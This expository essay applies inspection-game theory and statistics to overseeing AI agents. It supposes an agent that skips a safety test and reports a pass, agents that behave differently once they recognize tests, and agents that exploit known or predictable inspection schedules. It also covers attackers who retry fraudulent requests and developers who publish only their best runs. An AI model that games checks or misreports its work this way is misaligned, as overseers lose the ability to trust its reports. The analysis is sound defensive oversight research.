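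The amount of computation these forecasts take depends on the monitor's access. A monitor with access to output probabilities can find the chance of a particular sentence in one calculation, even if it is one in a million. A monitor who sees only outputs would need millions of runs to measure the same chance. But a harmful answer can take many forms, and the calculation covers only one of them. When Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such probabilities with less computation, by searching the model's internal activity for states that lead to the rare output. It also suggests using the estimates in this kind of forecast.

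### When real prompts differ from test prompts

Both the $3/n$ bound and these forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in actual use. Jones and colleagues changed the number of prompts between test and use but kept the kind of prompt the same.

Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's real work involves a tool that the tests never included. The tests give no information about that 2 percent, so the agent could misbehave in all of it. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound on the overall rate is

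$$0.98 \times 0.3\% + 2\% \approx 2.3\%.$$

After 100,000 clean runs, it is still slightly above 2 percent, because the extra runs all test the part of the work that was already covered.

Including a few such prompts doesn't help much. If the tool appears in 10 of 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate for tasks with that tool is about 26 percent. If customers then use the tool in a fifth of their requests, those requests alone could bring the overall rate to about 5 percent.

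Users can also deliberately make real prompts differ from those in tests. A user who is trying to make an agent leak a file will keep changing the request until something works, so the prompts the agent receives depend on its weaknesses. Test results can also be a poor guide when an agent recognizes tests, because its rate of misbehavior in them can be zero however often it misbehaves elsewhere.

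Developers can search directly for bad prompts by having a program optimize the wording until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues note that this search may find prompts so strange that no one would write them, and may miss ordinary ones.

They also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, on the prompts users send. The developer would then see a rising maximum before the first bad output, and the forecast would stay current as the prompts change. But the count of clean runs must restart when the developer replaces the model, because the old runs tested a different agent.

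## When randomness can be exploited, and how an overseer should respond

Tests can measure how often an agent misbehaves, but an agent that cares about being caught may behave differently when the overseer checks more or less often. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. Research on it began with arms control in the 1960s, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir explain in *Inspection Games* (1995), and later spread to many other fields that require inspections.

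### The equilibrium of the inspection game

Suppose an agent has to run a slow safety test before it changes a company's software, but could skip the test and report that the software passed. If it skips the test, the agent gains $b$ if nobody notices, perhaps because it finishes sooner, and loses $f$ if the overseer catches it. The loss $f$ might stand for a lower reward in training or fewer permissions. The overseer loses $c$ by inspecting, which always exposes a skipped test and prevents any damage. If a skipped test goes unnoticed, the overseer loses $L$, which is more than $c$. In each cell below, the agent's payoff comes first.

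| | Overseer inspects | Overseer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, $-c$ | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | $-f$, $-c$ | $b$, $-L$ |

As in matching pennies, no pair of pure strategies is stable. If the agent always complies, the overseer does better by not inspecting. The agent then does better by breaking the rules, which gives the overseer a reason to inspect again.

Let $p$ be the probability of an inspection and $v$ the probability of a violation. A violation has an expected payoff of $(1-p)b - pf$ to the agent, while complying pays 0. An inspection costs the overseer $c$ and saves $vL$ on average. Both players are indifferent when

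$$p = \frac{b}{b+f}, \qquad v = \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $b = 1$, $f = 9$, $c = 1$ and $L = 50$, the overseer inspects 10 percent of runs and the agent violates in 2 percent. The overseer loses 1 per run on average, as much as if it inspected every run.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses a similar model for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The probability of a check should equal the fare divided by the fine, so with a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors would check 5 percent of passengers. In equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, but Munich's treasurer had complained in 1997 that they covered only about half of it.

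### Why a heavier penalty lowers inspection

If the overseer raises the penalty from 9 to 19 and keeps inspecting 10 percent of runs, a violation has an expected payoff of −1 and the agent stops violating. Inspections then find nothing, so the overseer cuts back. Once it inspects fewer than 5 percent of runs, violating again has a positive expected payoff. In the new equilibrium, the overseer inspects 5 percent of runs, and the agent still violates in 2 percent because $c$ and $L$ haven't changed. Unnoticed violations rise slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9 percent of runs. Halving the cost of an inspection would lower the violation rate to 1 percent.

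*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) argues that it is a mistake to treat a rational opponent like the weather, which it calls the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Police can respond to how often people speed, whereas rain doesn't respond to whether people carry umbrellas. Tsebelis concluded that penalties affect how often police enforce the law, not how often people break it.

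In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco replied that the game should be a repeated one. Peter Ordeshook replied that two-player games are not enough and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis defended his analysis in the same exchange.

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction with 196 people. Some participants could steal from each other, gaining 5 points per theft. Each had an inspector, who could spend 5 points to check on them and earned 10 for catching a theft. The fine was 6 points for half of the 30 rounds and 25 points for the other half. In equilibrium, people should steal half the time at either fine, while inspectors should check 83 percent of the time at the low fine and 20 percent at the high one.

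Theft and inspection both fell when the fine was higher, whichever fine came first. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters crime because people are not perfectly rational. The logit model of noisy choice also predicts both declines. At a precision of 0.2, its predicted theft rate falls from 59 to 28 percent and its predicted inspection rate from 54 to 39 percent.

When they reasoned, the models in Foster's game responded strongly to their own payoffs, much as people do. A heavier penalty may therefore deter an AI agent directly too, although none of these models faced an inspector.

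### Committing to random inspection

The overseer can do much better if it commits to an inspection rate and the agent knows this. At a rate of 11 percent, a violation has an expected payoff of −0.1, so an agent that maximizes its payoff always complies. The overseer then loses 0.11 per run instead of 1.

In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves a general version and credits the basic idea to Michael Maschler. Under fairly mild conditions on the payoffs, an inspector who can commit uses the same inspection rate as in the ordinary equilibrium, but the other player complies every time. Commitment also makes heavier penalties useful. With a penalty of 19, any fixed rate above 5 percent deters the agent.

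The committed overseer is the clearest case of deliberate randomizing in this literature. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that people who randomize on purpose usually do so to influence what others do, and the overseer randomizes for this reason. The odds also matter to it, since 9 percent would fail and 30 percent would waste money.

An overseer that announces an inspection rate may not keep to it. Once the agent complies, every inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the overseer is tempted to stop. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a statement without commitment fails if the speaker would gain by going back on it, because the other player expects this. An overseer can make its promise believable by building a reputation. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), this is the usual justification for assuming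 commitment in security games.

Maschler's version used a "roulette wheel", a device whose odds others can check. An overseer could have a program choose which runs to inspect, lock in the program's random seed before the runs begin and publish the seed afterwards. Outsiders could then confirm that the overseer inspected the runs the program chose. The agent must also be told about the commitment, so the overseer should state the inspection rate in the prompt or include it in the agent's training.

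The overseer should make the inspection rate public but keep each draw secret until the agent has acted. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from choosing at random which pure strategy to commit to, because in the second case the other player sees the result before moving. If the agent could see which 11 percent of runs the overseer would inspect, it would violate in the other 89 percent, and the overseer would lose about 44.6 per run. Avenhaus suspects that something similar happened in Munich, where habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time. An inspected run should therefore look like any other until it is over.

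#### How much to inspect

At exactly 10 percent, the agent is indifferent. Theorists usually assume that it then does what the overseer prefers, but this is risky. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that for almost all payoffs, if the best commitment involves randomizing, the other player has a reply that is equally good for itself but leaves the committed player worse off. In this example, at 10 percent, the overseer loses 0.1 per run if the agent complies and 45.1 if it always violates.

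By comparison, the overseer loses little by adding a safety margin. Inspecting 20 percent of runs subtracts 0.2 per run from its payoff and deters any agent whose gain from a violation is below 2.25, more than twice the assumed value.

The overseer must inspect more often if inspections sometimes miss violations. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a state complies only if its chance of escaping detection is low enough. Here, the agent's chance of being caught has to exceed 10 percent. If an inspection catches a violation only half the time, the overseer must inspect more than 20 percent of runs. If it catches one less than a tenth of the time, even inspecting every run won't deter the agent.

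False alarms raise the required inspection rate further because they reduce the benefit of complying. If inspections expose half of all violations but also flag a tenth of honest runs, and the overseer punishes both equally, it has to inspect about 24 percent of runs.

A fixed quota of inspections can fail if the agent can count them. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has a limited number of visits that the other player can see. With one visit for ten periods and a penalty nine times the gain, the inspector should use it in the first period with probability 1/19. If the visit is still unused, this probability rises each period and reaches 1/11 with two periods left. Committing to these probabilities keeps the other player honest while a visit remains, but after the last one, he violates whenever he can gain from it. An overseer can avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each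 run, whether to inspect it.

Paying inspectors for each violation they catch can backfire. Andreozzi (2004) found in *Rewarding policemen increases crime* that when inspectors can commit to an inspection rate, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. In the example here, this could happen if a contractor does the inspections, earns 5 for each violation it finds and doesn't bear the cost of those it misses. If it inspects 11 percent of runs, the agent complies and the contractor pays for inspections without earning anything. If it inspects 9 percent, the agent always violates and the contractor earns 0.36 per run. The overseer should set the rate itself or pay the contractor per inspection.

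Security agencies already use models of this kind. Bulinski and colleagues list systems for Los Angeles airport, air marshal scheduling, US Coast Guard patrols, fare inspection and wildlife protection. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) may be a closer match for an overseer of AI agents, since it models one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-lived, imperfectly rational offenders.

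### Other explanations for the same 2 percent

An overseer who finds violations in 2 percent of runs can't conclude that the agent is playing the equilibrium. A strategic agent would choose this rate only if it knew how much inspections cost the overseer and how much violations harm it. To test this, the overseer could halve the cost of inspections and tell the agent. An agent playing the equilibrium would then violate in only 1 percent of runs, although its own payoffs haven't changed. If the rate stays at 2 percent, the overseer should consider other explanations, which call for different remedies.

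If the randomness is noise, such as an agent forgetting the test in 2 percent of runs, neither penalties nor announced inspections change how often it forgets. An overseer who commits to inspecting 11 percent of runs expects to lose 0.11 per run but actually loses 1, because 89 percent of the skipped tests still go unnoticed.

The remedy is to repair the agent or add a backup. Suppose a second copy of the agent checks whether the test was run. If the copies make independent mistakes, both will miss a skipped test in 0.04 percent of runs, and the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.02. The second copy is worth having if it costs less than 0.98 per run. If both copies make the same mistakes, the second does not reduce the loss.

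Mistaking strategy for noise is worse. At a violation rate of 2 percent, an inspection costs as much as it saves on average, so an overseer who thinks the violations are noise may stop inspecting. If the agent is in fact strategic, it will then violate in every run, and the overseer will lose 50 each time.

Noise and strategy can also occur together. If the agent forgets the test in 1 percent of runs and the overseer hasn't committed to an inspection rate, the total violation rate in equilibrium is still 2 percent, and deliberate violations make up the rest. Preventing the accidents would then only increase deliberate violations. This agrees with Avenhaus's remark that passengers who forget their monthly tickets don't change the results much. If accidents alone exceed 2 percent, the overseer should inspect every run, which also deters deliberate violations.

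Suppose the gain from skipping a test, $b$, depends on how slow the test is, which only the agent knows in advance. Across runs, $b$ varies evenly from 0 to 2, and the agent violates when $b$ is above $9p/(1-p)$. The overseer is still indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting at a violation rate of 2 percent, so in equilibrium the agent violates only when $b$ exceeds 1.96. To keep the threshold there, the overseer must inspect about 17.9 percent of runs instead of 10 percent.

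Every violation occurs among the slowest 2 percent of tests, but the choices look random to an overseer who doesn't know about the slow tests. A random inspection finds a violation one time in 50, while an inspection of one of the slowest tests finds one every time until the agent adapts. If the overseer learns to recognize these tests and inspects all of them as well, it can stop the remaining violations for about 0.016 more per run.

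The random inspections are still needed because they deter the agent from skipping the faster tests. The best approach is to inspect each test at a rate slightly above $b/(b+9)$. This requires inspecting 9.7 percent of runs on average, compared with 18.2 percent if every test is inspected at the same rate. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put the most effort where violations are most profitable, although violations also concentrate there.

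An overseer who assumes that the agent always gains 1 from skipping the test would commit to inspecting 11 percent of runs and expect full compliance. But the agent would skip the test whenever its gain exceeded about 1.11, which happens in 44 percent of runs, and the overseer would lose about 20 per run.

**The agent's uncertainty.** The agent may skip the test because it wrongly believes that a change is exempt. Suppose it knows the overseer will always find out, so it expects to gain 1 from skipping if the change is exempt and to lose 9 if it isn't. It skips the test when it is more than 90 percent sure that the change is exempt. Raising the penalty to 19 raises this threshold to 95 percent.

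If the agent is 93 percent sure that each of 100 changes is exempt, and 93 of them are, the heavier penalty prevents 7 violations but causes 93 unnecessary tests. An overseer who tells the agent which changes are exempt, or lets it ask, can prevent the violations without the extra tests. An overseer who mistakes the agent's uncertainty for strategy may see the drop in violations, conclude that the penalty worked, and never notice the wasted time.

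The 2 percent may also be the overseer's own estimate, before seeing any runs, of the chance that a new agent skips tests. If the agent either always or never skips them, inspecting the first of 10,000 runs costs 1 and has an expected benefit of about 10,000, because it could expose a habit that would cost 50 in every run. If each run instead has an independent 2 percent risk, the same inspection saves only 1 on average. The overseer should therefore inspect a new agent heavily at the start, even if the average risk alone would barely justify it.

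The overseer can distinguish some of these cases by announcing different inspection rates in tests where a violation does no harm. The table shows how often the agent is expected to violate at each rate.

| Announced inspection rate | Strategic agent, gain always 1 | Strategic agent, private gain from 0 to 2 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 76% | 2% |
| 8% | 100% | 61% | 2% |
| 12% | 0% | 39% | 2% |
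| 20% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

A sudden drop suggests the agent weighs a fixed gain against the penalty, and a gradual drop suggests the gain differs between runs. A flat line could mean noise, or it could mean the agent doesn't believe the announcement or has recognized the test. The overseer can check for uncertainty separately by making the rule clearer while keeping the inspection rate the same.

### Opponents who learn a widely used model

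Other people can exploit an agent too. If its choices are predictable, an opponent can learn them from experience. Foster points out that when many users delegate decisions to the same model, what an opponent learns from one instance may help against the others if their prompts and settings are similar.

A widely used model is a more attractive target because an opponent that discovers one of its habits can exploit it against every company using the model. Suppose it costs an opponent 200 to discover a habit that earns it 0.25 each time it meets the model. If one company's agent meets the opponent 100 times, the opponent earns only 25, which doesn't cover the cost of discovery. But if 1,000 companies use the model in the same way, it earns 25,000. A company that looked only at its own agent would not see this risk.

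Most of the models in the game stayed exploitable even with a random-number tool, so Foster recommends assessing separately whether a model chooses good odds and whether it follows them. If the user already knows the right odds, it is more direct to state them in the instructions and provide the tool. Auditing how often the model makes each choice can reveal a problem before release but doesn't correct it.

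### Anyone who can keep trying

Randomness can also help an attacker, because a rare mistake becomes likely over enough tries. If an agent wrongly approves a fraudulent request 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one approval in 100 independent tries is about 63 percent. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a company's software automatically resubmits every payment that the agent refuses.

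Another agent might always approve one fraudulent wording in 100 and always refuse the rest. A person who tries 100 randomly chosen wordings still has about a 63 percent chance of success, but once they find one that works, they can use it every time and share it with others. With the noisy agent, repeating a successful request works only 1 percent of the time. Making an agent more consistent therefore makes it harder to succeed by repeating a refused request, but makes any remaining weakness easier to reuse.

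Limiting the number of tries helps against both. With ten tries instead of 100, the chance of success falls to 9.6 percent. The overseer could also make the software derive its seed from the request, so identical requests always get the same answer. This stops simple repetition from working, although changing one word would produce a new draw.

Random inspection is useful here too. Suppose the overseer inspects 10 percent of refused requests and blocks anyone it catches attempting fraud. On each try, the attacker has a 1 percent chance of success and a 9.9 percent chance of being refused and then caught. The chance of succeeding first is

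$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.099} \approx 9.2\%,$$

even if there is no limit on tries. This works only if the overseer can connect the attempts to one person, because an attacker who can open a new account after each block can start again.

### Reporting the best run

A developer can exploit randomness without changing the agent by running a test several times and publishing the best result. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, independently of the others. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points across runs, and the best of ten runs will average about 67.5 percent. A competitor with a better agent, one that solves 65 percent of tasks on average, would look worse if it reported its average score.

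Selective reporting is more dangerous in safety tests. If an agent leaks a file in 1 percent of tasks, a run of 100 tasks has a 37 percent chance of showing no leaks. A developer who does five such runs has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one with no leaks to publish.

The $3/n$ bound also fails if the developer chooses which runs to count. A run of 100 tasks with no leaks would normally suggest a leak rate below about 3 percent. But if an agent leaks in 4 percent of tasks, a developer who repeats the 100-task test 100 times has an 82 percent chance of getting at least one run with no leaks.

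The overseer can prevent this by choosing the seeds and by requiring the developer to register the number of runs in advance and report the result of every run, including any that crashed or that it stopped early.
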